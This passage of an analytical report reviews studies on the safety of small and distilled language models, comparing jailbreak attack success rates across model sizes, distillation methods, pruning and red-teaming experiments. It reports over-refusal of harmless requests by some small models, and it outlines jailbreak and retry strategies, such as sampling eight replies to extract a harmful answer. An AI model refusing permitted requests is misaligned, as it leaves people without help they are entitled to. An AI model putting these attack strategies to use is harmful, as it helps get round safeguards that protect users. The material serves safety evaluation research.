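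Even the five distilled models that began as base models refused around 60% of the risky Chinese questions. The general samples taken from V3's training may have contained refusals, or the base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations in their pre-training text. The second explanation is plausible, since DeepSeek says that some of the web pages it used to train V3-Base contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

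### A repair with 50,000 samples

Both explanations support adding safety training after distillation. China Unicom did this with all seven models. Zhang and colleagues assembled about 50,000 samples, roughly a sixteenth as many as DeepSeek used for distillation. Some covered areas such as discrimination and infringement of rights, while others contained worked reasoning to preserve the models' problem-solving ability. The team then fine-tuned all the weights of each model.

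The published averages cover the six students and the whole family of seven, so R1's own results can be worked out from the difference.

| | Risks identified | Risky questions refused | Responsible replies | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six chat models, average | 76.17% | 60.65% | 55.58% | 5.58% |
| Six students, average | 74.00% | 59.36% | 50.65% | 3.13% |
| Six students after repair | 83.12% | 66.92% | 65.88% | 1.55% |
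| R1 (calculated) | about 71% | about 68% | about 67% | about 0.7% |
| R1 after repair (calculated) | about 92% | about 81% | about 79% | about 0% |

After the repair, the students did better on average than the chat models on all four measures. This directly supports the premise that safety training raises safety scores, because each model is compared with itself and its size doesn't change. The refusal rate rose by an average of 8.39 points across all seven models. The study's text gives 18.39, which doesn't match its table and is probably a misprint.

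R1's results before the repair illustrate the measurement problem. The model was worse at identifying risks than four of its students, yet it refused more risky questions than any of them. Its lead in refusals was modest, about 5 points over the best student, and may have come from the final round of harmlessness training. If so, that lead is the only visible effect of the uneven training within the family.

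The repair raised R1's accuracy at identifying risks by 20.29 points, the largest gain, and the 1.5B student's by 5.34, the smallest. The gap between them grew from about 17 points to about 32. A ceiling on the scores can't explain the 1.5B student's smaller gain, because that model had more room to improve. R1's refusals also rose the most, by 13.39 points, compared with an average of about 7.6 for the students.

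That looks like the case where more capable models learn more from the same training, so equal effort widens the gap, but the evidence is too limited to rely on heavily. R1 had already been through harmlessness training that the distilled models lacked, which may have made the new training more effective. Identifying risks also depends partly on a model's ability. Zhang and colleagues describe only the largest and smallest gains by model, which is not enough to tell whether the benefit grows steadily with size.

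The students lost little reasoning ability. The largest drop on a set of mathematics problems was 3.1 points, for the 8B Llama student. Scores on a programming test fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points, while one student gained 5 points on graduate-level science questions.

The safety gains are less certain outside the benchmark. The same team created the training samples and the test, which focus on similar subjects, so the models may have learned to do well on questions of that type. The evaluation included no jailbreaks and no harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Some of the extra refusals could therefore be over-refusals, and the repaired models might still be almost as easy for a determined attacker to trick as before.

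## What a student model learns when safety is distilled

Lack of effort can't be the whole reason that small models have weak safeguards. DeepSeek's distilled R1 models had no harmlessness stage, but other researchers have since distilled safety on purpose, with mixed results. Most students become much safer, some hardly change, and a few get worse.

A student can be weak on safety because the developer left safety data out of its training, because it absorbed little of the data it got, or because compression later damaged its safeguards. In the equation S = a + bC + gE, which relates safety (S) to capability (C) and effort (E), leaving data out lowers E, and only this is uneven safety training in the usual sense. Poor absorption lowers *g*, the safety gained from each unit of effort. Compression reduces safety after the developer has already put in the effort.

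### Learning to reason about a policy

Most work on distilling safety into small models uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through a written safety policy before it replies. In the distilled version, a teacher model receives a harmful request and the relevant part of the policy, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A classifier removes samples whose answers it judges harmful. The developer then deletes the policy text from the remaining samples and fine-tunes the student on them, so the student has to learn the rules from examples of the teacher applying them. Even a teacher with weak safeguards can be useful, because it is given the policy and the classifier filters out many of its mistakes.

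In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on three small chat models. They compared it with refusal training, which used the same harmful requests but only the final answers, and with their own two-stage method, also called EASE. The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 disguised harmful requests, and on 370 harmful requests from real conversations with ChatGPT.

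| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WildJailbreak** | | | |
| No added training | 42.79% | 46.70% | 32.50% |
| Refusal training | 23.26% | 18.50% | 12.73% |
| Deliberative alignment | 11.70% | 11.20% | 11.10% |
| EASE | 6.90% | 5.35% | 3.35% |
| **Real conversations** | | | |
| No added training | 32.16% | 29.19% | 40.27% |
| Refusal training | 17.30% | 19.46% | 26.12% |
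| Deliberative alignment | 12.16% | 12.97% | 21.89% |
| EASE | 11.89% | 12.16% | 8.38% |

Small models can learn a lot about safety. Training the 1.5B model on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers led to half the attack success rate on WildJailbreak than training on the answers alone. Both versions used the same harmful requests, so the difference would not show up in a count of safety prompts.

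Deliberative alignment makes a model reason about everything, including harmless questions. On a common-sense test, the 1.5B model's average reply grew from 29 tokens to 317, a serious drawback in a model people choose for its speed. EASE fixes this with a second stage. The team collected 1,500 disguised requests that the original model had failed to refuse and had the teacher write reasoning for them. They mixed these samples with direct refusals of undisguised harmful requests and direct answers to ordinary ones. The student learned to reason mainly when a request looked like a jailbreak, and its average common-sense reply shrank to 31 tokens.

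The WildJailbreak scores probably overstate EASE's lead over deliberative alignment. The 1,500 requests in the second stage came from WildJailbreak's own training set, so the students had been trained on similar material. EASE was no better than deliberative alignment on a set of plain harmful requests, and on another set of jailbreaks the 1.5B model did slightly worse with EASE (3.45%) than with deliberative alignment (2.15%). The tests of general ability covered knowledge, common sense and mathematics, but not over-refusal.

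### Bigger teachers are not always better

Shi and colleagues give two reasons why small models have trouble with safety training. Extensive refusal training tends to damage a model's other abilities, and a small model has less capacity to spare. They also think a very powerful teacher's reasoning can be too complex for a small student to learn from.

To test the idea about teachers, Shi and colleagues trained the 1.5B Qwen model on samples from six teacher models. Three were ordinary chat models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The other three were the reasoning model R1 and its distilled versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models were better teachers than the chat models, and the 14B distilled model was the best. A 7B distilled model was too weak. It sometimes wrote harmful answers, and its student did badly even after the team filtered those answers out.

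This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from one student model and 250 test requests. At a safety rate of around 85%, a test of that size has a margin of error of more than four percentage points.

A larger study, Pathmanathan and Huang's *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), found evidence against the rule. It paired seven teachers with six students. The teachers were all six distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, but their students were not correspondingly safer. Students also did not consistently do better with a teacher closer to their own size. The table shows attack success rates on WildJailbreak for the three smallest teachers.

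| Student | Before distillation | 1.5B Qwen teacher | 7B Qwen teacher | 8B Llama teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.7% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | not given | 18.2% | 24.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.1% | 26.4% | 21.9% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.8% | 20.0% | 22.4% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.4% | 22.2% | 17.8% | 9.8% |

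Across the five students with a starting figure, the average fell from about 36% to between 17% and 21%, depending on the teacher, but individual results were erratic. The 8B Llama teacher produced both the safest and the least safe student in the table. With that teacher, the 14B Qwen model's rate fell by more than 25 points, while the 7B Qwen model's didn't improve. Both Qwen models had the same developer and went through the same procedure, so the difference is hard to attribute to effort.

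The smallest student, the 0.5B model, was safer than the 7B model with each of the three teachers, although limited capacity would predict the opposite. Some of its apparent safety may be failed attempts to comply, since it could solve at most 17.3% of a set of school mathematics problems after this training.

Weak teachers did clearly reduce the student's general ability. Pathmanathan and Huang report that the 14B student lost roughly half of its general performance when it learned from the 1.5B teacher. It solved 44.2% of the mathematics problems, compared with 77.4% when it learned from the 8B Llama teacher. A developer that picks a small teacher to save money could end up with a student that is fairly safe but much less useful.

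The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable. Before any added training, the 1.5B Qwen model fulfilled 4.79% of the requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark in Shi and colleagues' tests and 25.8% in Pathmanathan and Huang's. Both teams used the same classifier to judge the replies, so something else in the set-up must have differed, and it affected the results more than many of the training methods did.

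### Old habits that survive

The students had learned to refuse many of the requests they failed on, but didn't do so reliably. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight replies to each harmful request and found that, in a large share of the cases where a student had first given a harmful answer, more than half of its replies were safe. This inconsistency matters when an attacker can try again. If a model refuses a request 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries eight times has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) of getting at least one harmful answer.

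Pathmanathan and Huang trace the student's harmful answers to the model it was before distillation. They call this the base model, although in these experiments it was already a chat model with some safety training. They first compared next-token probabilities before and after distillation using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that some distillation methods also use. The probabilities differed less on harmful answers than on safe ones, which suggests that the harmful answers were closer to what the original model would have written.

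They got a clearer separation by looking inside the models. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, or vector. If h_new and h_old are the two versions' vectors at the last token of a reply, their similarity is

similarity = (h_new · h_old) / (|h_new| |h_old|).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Harmful replies tended to have higher similarity, as if the new training had barely changed them.

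This led to a way of making the students safer without retraining them. The system generates eight replies and keeps the one least similar to the original model. The table gives the average change relative to taking a single reply, so a 30% reduction would lower an attack success rate from 20% to 14%.

| How the system picks one of eight replies | DAN jailbreaks | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Mathematics score | Knowledge score |
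|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.5% | −0.3% | +2.6% | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| Highest self-certainty | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% | +6.0% | −5.8% |
| Largest divergence from the original | −19.1% | −17.0% | −31.9% | −29.8% | −36.4% |
| Lowest similarity at layer 12 | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% | −7.6% | −11.4% |

Choosing the reply the student was most certain of made attacks succeed much more often, so a student's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is safe. The similarity method also worked on students after a further round of reinforcement learning, cutting the three attack success rates by 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%. Choosing the best layer separately for each model and benchmark gave larger reductions, but these are an upper bound because a developer wouldn't know the best layer in advance.

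The method doesn't always help. For the 7B Qwen student with the 8B Llama teacher, it raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 25.0% to 34.7%. It also requires eight replies for every request and a copy of the original model, which cancels much of the saving from using a small model.

When Pathmanathan and Huang applied the same selection to ordinary chat models, comparing them with their pre-trained versions, it made almost no difference. They take this to mean that the unreliability comes from adding reasoning to a model, not from instruction tuning in general.

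The link to the original model is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. Picking the reply least like the original also lowered scores on harmless mathematics and knowledge questions, so the measure seems to capture distance from both good and bad old behaviour. A more direct test would apply identical distillation to two students of the same size and design, one of which started with much weaker safeguards. If that student still gave more harmful answers afterwards, that would be good evidence that its earlier behaviour had survived.

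If a student model's existing safety behaviors survive distillation, the safety work that went into the original model still matters afterward. A developer could spend the same amount on distilling safety into two students and get different results because one was safer to begin with.

### Safe answers that made students less safe

One attempt to distil refusals backfired. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues, a different team from the one at China Unicom, tried to make small models safer in languages other than English. They collected replies from a teacher model, OpenAI's o1-mini, to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three chat models on those replies. The students saw only the final replies because OpenAI doesn't expose the teacher's reasoning or token probabilities.

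The test had 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages, some of which were new to the students. The teacher fulfilled 3.1% of them. The students got worse:

| Student | Before distillation | After training on all the teacher's replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

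The increases for Gemma and Qwen held up when the team repeated the training with different random seeds. Llama's increase was small enough to be chance, though the model gave fewer safe replies and more that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Gemma was still at 19.8% when the team trained all of its weights instead of a small set of added ones.

The attack success rate also rose for larger students, by 8.43 points for a 13B Llama model, 6.84 for a 12B Gemma and 0.85 for a 14B Qwen. Both Gemma models got much worse and both Qwen models did comparatively well, so model family seems to matter more than size, at least in this range.

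The teacher's more thoughtful replies appear to have caused much of the students' loss of safety. Another model classed 57.2% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" cases, which were safe but close to harmful territory, such as careful discussions of controversial history. When the team trained new students on the simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer than before training, and Gemma's loss of safety shrank by more than half.

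The simple refusals would have made up only about 16,000 samples, so the safer students had over 40% less safety data than the others. If developers published the number of safety examples behind each model, a reader making a comparison like this one could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model with more examples was safer. However, training only on refusals could increase over-refusal.

Zhang and colleagues propose two further causes. One is that students magnify the teacher's mistakes. If o1-mini had failed on the training prompts as often as it did on the test, roughly 870 of the samples would have been harmful, and the team doesn't describe filtering them out. The other is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model already knew. All three students got worse at mathematics, which the team treats as evidence of forgetting. But the students trained on simple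 refusals declined about as much in mathematics, and two of them became safer. Forgetting may have contributed to the safety losses, but the mathematics scores don't show that it did.

The missing reasoning can't be the whole problem either, because Shi and colleagues' refusal training also used only final answers and made all three of their students safer. More detailed information from the teacher doesn't guarantee a safer student. Zhang and colleagues cite an anonymous paper, then under review, which found that training students on the teacher's token probabilities damaged safety even more than training them on its replies.

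Some of the original models' apparent safety came from incompetence. Before distillation, 87% of Qwen's replies in Swahili were nonsensical or irrelevant, so they counted neither as safe nor as successful attacks. After distillation, Qwen was more fluent in Swahili and gave more harmful answers.

### Safeguards lost in trimming

A model can also lose safeguards without anyone deciding to spend less on safety. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, studied models that answer questions about images in *Layer-wise Alignment* (2024). An image encoder in these models converts each picture into a form the language model can use. Skipping some of the encoder's layers makes the models faster, which is useful in phones and cars, as TechRadar's *Researchers find a way to address the problem of AI forgetting* explains. But when the team skipped layers in LLaVA-1.5,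 an open model, it began to answer harmful requests it had previously refused, even though the pictures were harmless and the language model was unchanged. Bachu and colleagues think the language model was receiving input unlike anything in its safety training. When the encoder stopped in its last eight layers, attacks succeeded about half the time on average. Retraining the language model on the shortened encoder's output cut this to between 4% and 22%, depending on the test, and hardly affected its accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures. TechRadar overstates this result when it reports that the retrained model consistently refused. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer prunes a language model or stores its weights with fewer bits.

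### Finding out why a student is weak

A developer can check the training set for safety data and add some if it is missing. China Unicom's results with the R1 students suggest that a fairly small amount can help. Rerunning the safety tests after compression would reveal any damage, and retraining on the original safety data may repair it.

Poor absorption is harder to diagnose. One approach is to test the student on the harmful requests it was trained on. If it still fulfils many of them, it hasn't absorbed the training. If it refuses those but fulfils new ones, it has learned too narrowly, and more varied requests are likely to help more than additional requests of the same kind. Drawing several replies to each request can reveal a third possibility, that the student can refuse but doesn't do so every time.

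One model can have all of these problems. Suppose a developer distils a student mostly on mathematics, adds a batch of unsuitable refusals and then shrinks the model to fit on a phone. The finished model's attack success rate alone would not show how much each step contributed to it.

These experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters and far less money than a large AI company can spend. OpenAI or Anthropic may have better ways of distilling safety into small models. Still, the results weaken the case for assuming that a company spent less on safety for a model because that model is less safe. GPT-6 Luna may resist jailbreaks less well than Astra because the same training worked less well on it. Even a published safety budget for each model would not rule that out.

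## Small and large models compared on harmful requests

In most independent tests, small open models fulfil harmful requests more often on average than large ones. But two models with about a billion parameters each can differ more in how often they do so than a small and a large model from the same developer, so size can't fully explain the gap.

### Fifty-nine small models

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests. The researchers, a different team from the one behind *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested 59 chat models from 15 families, with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They gave every model the same 70 harmful questions, both as plain requests and inside eleven kinds of jailbreak. For comparison, they ran the same tests on two larger models, Qwen3 14B and StableLM 2 12B.

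Of the 59 small models, 22 (37.3%) fulfilled more than half of the plain requests. The two larger models fulfilled 20.0% and 18.6% of them. Across all twelve ways of asking, 36 of the small models (61.0%) had an average attack success rate above 40%. Both larger models were also above 40%, so this second figure is weaker evidence against the small models than it would be alone.

The first percentage depends on the choice of models, and six of the 22 are successive versions of TinyLlama, a single 1.1-billion-parameter design. The questions cover 14 areas that AI companies' usage policies restrict, including political lobbying and financial advice, and some developers may never have trained their models to refuse questions about those.

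| Model | Plain requests fulfilled | Average of all twelve ways of asking | Most successful way of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2 Chat 1.6B | 75.7% | 68.0% | 84.3% |
| StableLM 2 Zephyr 1.6B | 61.4% | 63.3% | 78.6% |
| StableLM 2 Chat 12B | 18.6% | 51.4% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.7% | 45.2% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.3% | 50.4% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.9% | 40.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.0% | 40.6% | 95.7% |
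| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.4% | 29.1% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.1% | 39.3% | 88.6% |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 14.3% | 33.0% | 87.1% |
| MobiLlama 0.5B | 52.9% | 31.6% | 52.9% |

The StableLM 2 models show the clearest advantage for size. The 12B version fulfilled a quarter as many plain harmful requests as one of the 1.6B versions and less than a third as many as the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models learn safety constraints more effectively, but more or better safety training for the 12B model could also explain the difference. The best jailbreak, however, worked more often on the 12B model than on either small one.

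In the Qwen3 family, most of the improvement on plain requests comes between the two smallest models, 0.6B and 1.7B. From 4B to 14B, the rate falls by only about two questions in 70, and the two averages are level.

Across the 59 small models, size had almost no correlation with the average attack success rate (0.11). Capability had a stronger correlation, but its direction depended on the request. Models with higher MMLU scores gave fewer harmful answers to plain requests (−0.71) but more to two of the demanding jailbreaks (0.54 and 0.55). The first result looks like the familiar link between capability and safety. One plausible reason is that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta can afford both better pre-training and more safety work than a small research group, in which case the uneven effort would be between developers rather than between one developer's tiers.

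### Llama 3.2 and Phi-3

Meta's Llama 3.2 and Microsoft's Phi-3 are small models that did much better than most others of their size. Phi-3-mini fulfilled fewer plain requests than either of the larger models, and Llama 3.2 1B had a lower average than both. The 3B version of Llama 3.2 did worse than the 1B version, the reverse of the expected order.

Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, found the same exceptions in a study of 13 small models and three with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On plain harmful requests from five datasets, TinyLlama had an average attack success rate of 63.8%, while Llama 3.2 1B had 2.0%. These two models are nearly the same size, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. Phi-3-mini had a rate of 1.4%, lower than the 5.9% of the larger Llama 3 8B.

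The two studies report very different rates. Llama 3.2 1B fulfilled 2.0% of plain requests in one and 21.4% in the other, probably because the teams used different questions and classifiers to judge the replies. But in both, TinyLlama did badly on plain requests and Phi-3-mini did well, so the models' rough ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

Yi and colleagues report that larger models were slightly safer on plain requests and more noticeably so under jailbreaks. Their published averages don't really support the claim about jailbreaks. Across all 16 models, the rank correlation between size and attack success rate is about −0.3 on plain requests and only −0.1 on jailbreaks. Among the three Qwen2.5 models, the jailbreak success rate rose with size, from 34.3% at 0.5B to 50.4% at 3B.

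Wang and colleagues look to the training data to explain the exceptions. Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini on 3.3 trillion tokens, with an emphasis on "textbook-quality" text, while Meta used 9 trillion for Llama 3.2 3B, yet Phi-3-mini did better on both capability and safety. They suggest that careful selection of data may matter more than quantity, but warn that the two models also differ in architecture and safety training. Among all the small models, more training text correlated with fewer harmful answers to plain requests (−0.49) but not with better resistance to more advanced jailbreaks. Neither result measures how much safety post-training Meta or Microsoft did, which could easily be the more important difference.

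### Too weak to follow the request

MobiLlama 0.5B has a slightly better average than Phi-3-mini, although it fulfilled more than half of the plain harmful requests and Phi-3-mini only a seventh. The average makes MobiLlama look safer than it is, because the model couldn't handle complicated prompts. Every jailbreak worked less often on it than a plain request did, and one that unfolds over several turns worked on only one question in 70 (1.4%).

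Wang and colleagues checked this explanation by having another model score how relevant each reply was to the harmful request. The families that seemed to resist complicated jailbreaks while failing on plain requests gave the least relevant replies. Yi and colleagues found much the same in replies from TinyLlama, MobileLlama and MobiLlama. These models often produced meaningless phrases unrelated to the prompt, and the classifier counted them as harmless.

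Phi-3-mini offers a cleaner comparison because Microsoft released it in two versions of the same size, one that can take in about 4,000 tokens at a time and one that can take in 128,000. On three jailbreaks that use long prompts or conversations, the average attack success rate was 23% for the 4,000-token version and 37% for the 128,000-token version. The ability to take in more text seems to have made these attacks more likely to work.

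Weak models are also less useful to an attacker when they do comply. Many of the harmful replies from the weakest families were repetitive, and in one example TinyLlama repeated generic phrases instead of giving specific instructions. A raw attack success rate can therefore overstate the danger of a weak model's harmful answers, and it can also make the model look more cautious under jailbreaks than it is. The protection that comes from a model's weakness won't last as small models improve, so a new version could become more dangerous even with the same safety training.

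Counting explicit refusals helps distinguish caution from an inability to answer. In *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on American criminal law, Google's Gemma 2B resisted jailbreaks better than much larger models. It refused 62.9% to 92.4% of the time, depending on the jailbreak, and when it did comply, its answers were about as specific as those of larger models, so inability can't explain its resistance.

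In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Phi-3 and Mistral 7B gave no harmful answers to 94 questions, but they often returned nothing. The paper attributes the empty replies to a built-in safety gate. A fault in the software running the models could also produce empty replies, so the lack of harmful answers here is weak evidence of good safety training.

### Newer models and wider gaps in size

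The two studies above mostly compare small models with one another. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) covers a much wider range, from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, and finds a large gap. Each of its twelve models received 400 harmful requests, both in plain form and inside published jailbreaks.

| Model | Plain requests fulfilled | Jailbreaks fulfilled | Jailbreak replies that neither clearly refused nor clearly complied |
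|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini 3.8B | 4.8% | 25.4% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 1.8% | 12.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 13.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

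Phi is still an exception here. Llama 3.2 no longer is, and its good results in the earlier studies may depend on which jailbreaks the researchers chose. The two Gemini models are the only commercial tiers in the table. The cheaper Flash did 4 points worse than Pro on jailbreaks, which could be chance with 400 prompts.

Jailbreaks widened the gap between small and large models in percentage points, but much less so in odds. If p is the attack success rate,

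odds = p / (1 − p).

Jailbreaks raised the odds of a harmful answer eighteenfold for Qwen2.5 0.5B, from about 0.13 to 2.42, and about eightfold for the 72B model. Across all twelve models, the increase was between roughly 6 and 18 times. A gap that looks minor on plain requests can therefore become large under jailbreaks, even if the jailbreaks multiply both models' odds equally. For example, if two models fulfilled 2% and 10% of plain requests, multiplying their odds by ten would raise those rates to about 17% and 53%. This could partly explain why GPT-6 Luna was close to Astra on plain requests in OpenAI's tests but well behind on jailbreaks.

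Pal's study also ran most of the small models locally in compressed, 4-bit form and the large ones on commercial services that may have had their own filters. Compression is probably not the main cause of the gap, because both earlier studies found that it left Qwen2.5's resistance unchanged or slightly improved it. Filters and differences in how the models select each token are harder to rule out. To check whether incoherent replies explained the gap, Pal subtracted all of them from the attack success rates, and the small models other than Phi still averaged about 40%, compared with 16% for the large ones. The study is a preprint by one researcher, who did the work at a hackathon.

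Other comparisons within families give mixed results:

- Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD-SLM*, tested older models with nine jailbreaks. The average attack success rate fell from 43.8% to 32.7% between Llama 2 7B and 13B, and from 58.9% to 38.4% between Qwen1.5 7B and 14B. It rose from 55.3% to 63.9% between Vicuna 7B and 13B, but one jailbreak caused that whole increase. It worked on the smaller Vicuna 2.3% of the time and on the larger one 81.7%. Without it, the two models are level at about 62%.
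- For the distilled R1 models, Pal cites an earlier study in which one kind of jailbreak worked about 33% of the time at 1.5B and 55% at 32B. Pal also notes that HarmBench's creators found no link between size and robustness within families from 7B to 70B.
- In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Qwen3 1.7B was vulnerable on 71% of the questions and Gemma 3 1B on 63%, while the 4B version of each had no failures. Wang and colleagues found a far smaller difference between the same two Qwen models.

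*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) provides the best evidence on current model families. Its system generates new harmful prompts, many based on documented incidents, so that models can't do well just by having seen an old test. It also generates harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table includes gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models.

| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
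|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.4% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 1.1% | 16.4% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 2.9% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.6% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.3% | 1.3% |

The smallest Qwen3.5 model in the test was almost as safe as the largest, and far safer than the much bigger Llama 3.3 70B. But it refused more harmless requests than the larger Qwen3.5 models did, and gpt-oss 20B also refused more of them than gpt-oss 120B. The small models may be less able to tell a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous, and may avoid harmful answers partly by refusing more requests of all kinds.

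The Gemma figures are much less reliable. In a separate comparison of two automated graders, Deniz and colleagues give Gemma 3 27B a safety rate of 13.5%, which would mean that it answered 86.5% of harmful requests unsafely, compared with 14.5% in the main results. The Qwen3.5 models have safety rates above 97% in both sets of results, so the small gap between them seems reliable. The gap between the gpt-oss models is less certain, because the 20B model's rate of unsafe answers is 5.8% in the grader comparison, twice the figure in the main results.

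The gap between small and large models in the Qwen family has probably narrowed on harmful requests without heavy jailbreaking, at least for models with 4 billion parameters or more. There is no good evidence that it has closed on jailbreaks. These tests also don't allow a proper before-and-after comparison, which would require giving the same requests to very small and very large models from both an old family and its successor.

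### Comparing models from different developers

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that can't be meaningfully compared, because the attacks may differ or the measurement may not be valid. Using one test for every model solves only part of this problem, because the grader can be more accurate for some models than for others. Pal checked a tenth of the replies by hand and measured agreement with the automated grader on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement fell from 0.91 for the safest models to 0.71 for the least safe, so the highest attack success rates were the least certain.

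Comparing small and large models from different developers can't show why they differ or how much of the gap comes from size, even with perfect measurements, because companies train their models differently and may disagree about what a model should refuse. Such a comparison can still disprove the claim that small models are bound to be unsafe, since one well-tested exception is enough. Some of the worst small models, such as TinyLlama, have no flagship counterpart, so they widen the average gap between small and large models but aren't evidence of whether companies neglect their cheaper tiers.

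Comparing models of the same size with different training is more informative. One version of MiniCPM 2B had only supervised fine-tuning, while another also had direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the version with the extra training fulfilled 45.7% of plain harmful requests, compared with 18.6% for the other. They suspect that the preference data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few safety examples. If so, more post-training could make a model less safe.

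Training that covers safety lowered attack success rates. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model had an average attack success rate of 28.9% across the twelve ways of asking. Two other 1.5B models, distilled from the same family of teachers with explicit reasoning about safety, averaged 6.7% and 1.6%. Both rates were far lower than Qwen3 14B's, although rates this low could partly reflect over-refusal.

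Wang and colleagues also gave three of the weakest small models extra training against one kind of jailbreak. The average success rate of attacks on these models fell from 58% to 10% without any increase in model size, but the multi-turn jailbreak worked almost as often as before.

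## Experiments that separate safety training from model size

Researchers have measured the effect of size by giving models of different sizes the same safety training, and the effect of training by varying how much of it one model receives, though they have rarely done both in the same experiment. The results suggest that size alone does little for safety, but that the same training often improves safety more in larger models.

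### The same training at several sizes

Anthropic ran an early version of this experiment in 2022. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe how 324 crowdworkers tried to make AI assistants misbehave. The assistants had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four versions:

- a plain language model, which saw one sample conversation so that it would act as an assistant
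- the same model with 14 sample conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- a version that wrote 16 replies and showed only the two that a separate preference model rated least harmful
- a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to write replies that the preference model rates highly

The crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts without knowing which version they were attacking. The preference model scored each conversation by its most harmful reply. On this measure, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. The version that chose among 16 replies was the hardest to attack overall, often because it was evasive, but at 52 billion parameters the RLHF model matched it.

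The three RLHF models weren't trained in quite the same way. Each learned from a preference model of its own size, so the largest assistant also had the most capable preference model. All the preference models learned from attacks on a 52-billion-parameter assistant, and those examples may have suited the largest model best.

The grading was not independent of the training, because RLHF trains a model to raise the same score that Ganguli and colleagues used. The crowdworkers' own ratings of how well their attacks succeeded showed no clear trend with model size, but these ratings were noisy. When three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, their agreement with one another and with the crowdworker was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement.

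*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) covered a much wider range of model sizes. Most of its results come from Pythia, a family of ten models trained on the same text. The team turned these models into classifiers for simple tasks, such as spotting spam or telling whether a film review is positive. An attacker then added a short string of tokens to a text to try to change the classifier's answer. The team calculated the attack success rate using only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes didn't count as successful attacks.

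Larger classifiers that had not been trained against attacks were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, attacks worked nearly every time on the smallest model (7.6 million parameters) and less than 20% of the time on the largest (about 12 billion). In spam detection, they worked more often on a model with 6.7 billion parameters than on one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was comparing the lengths of two words.

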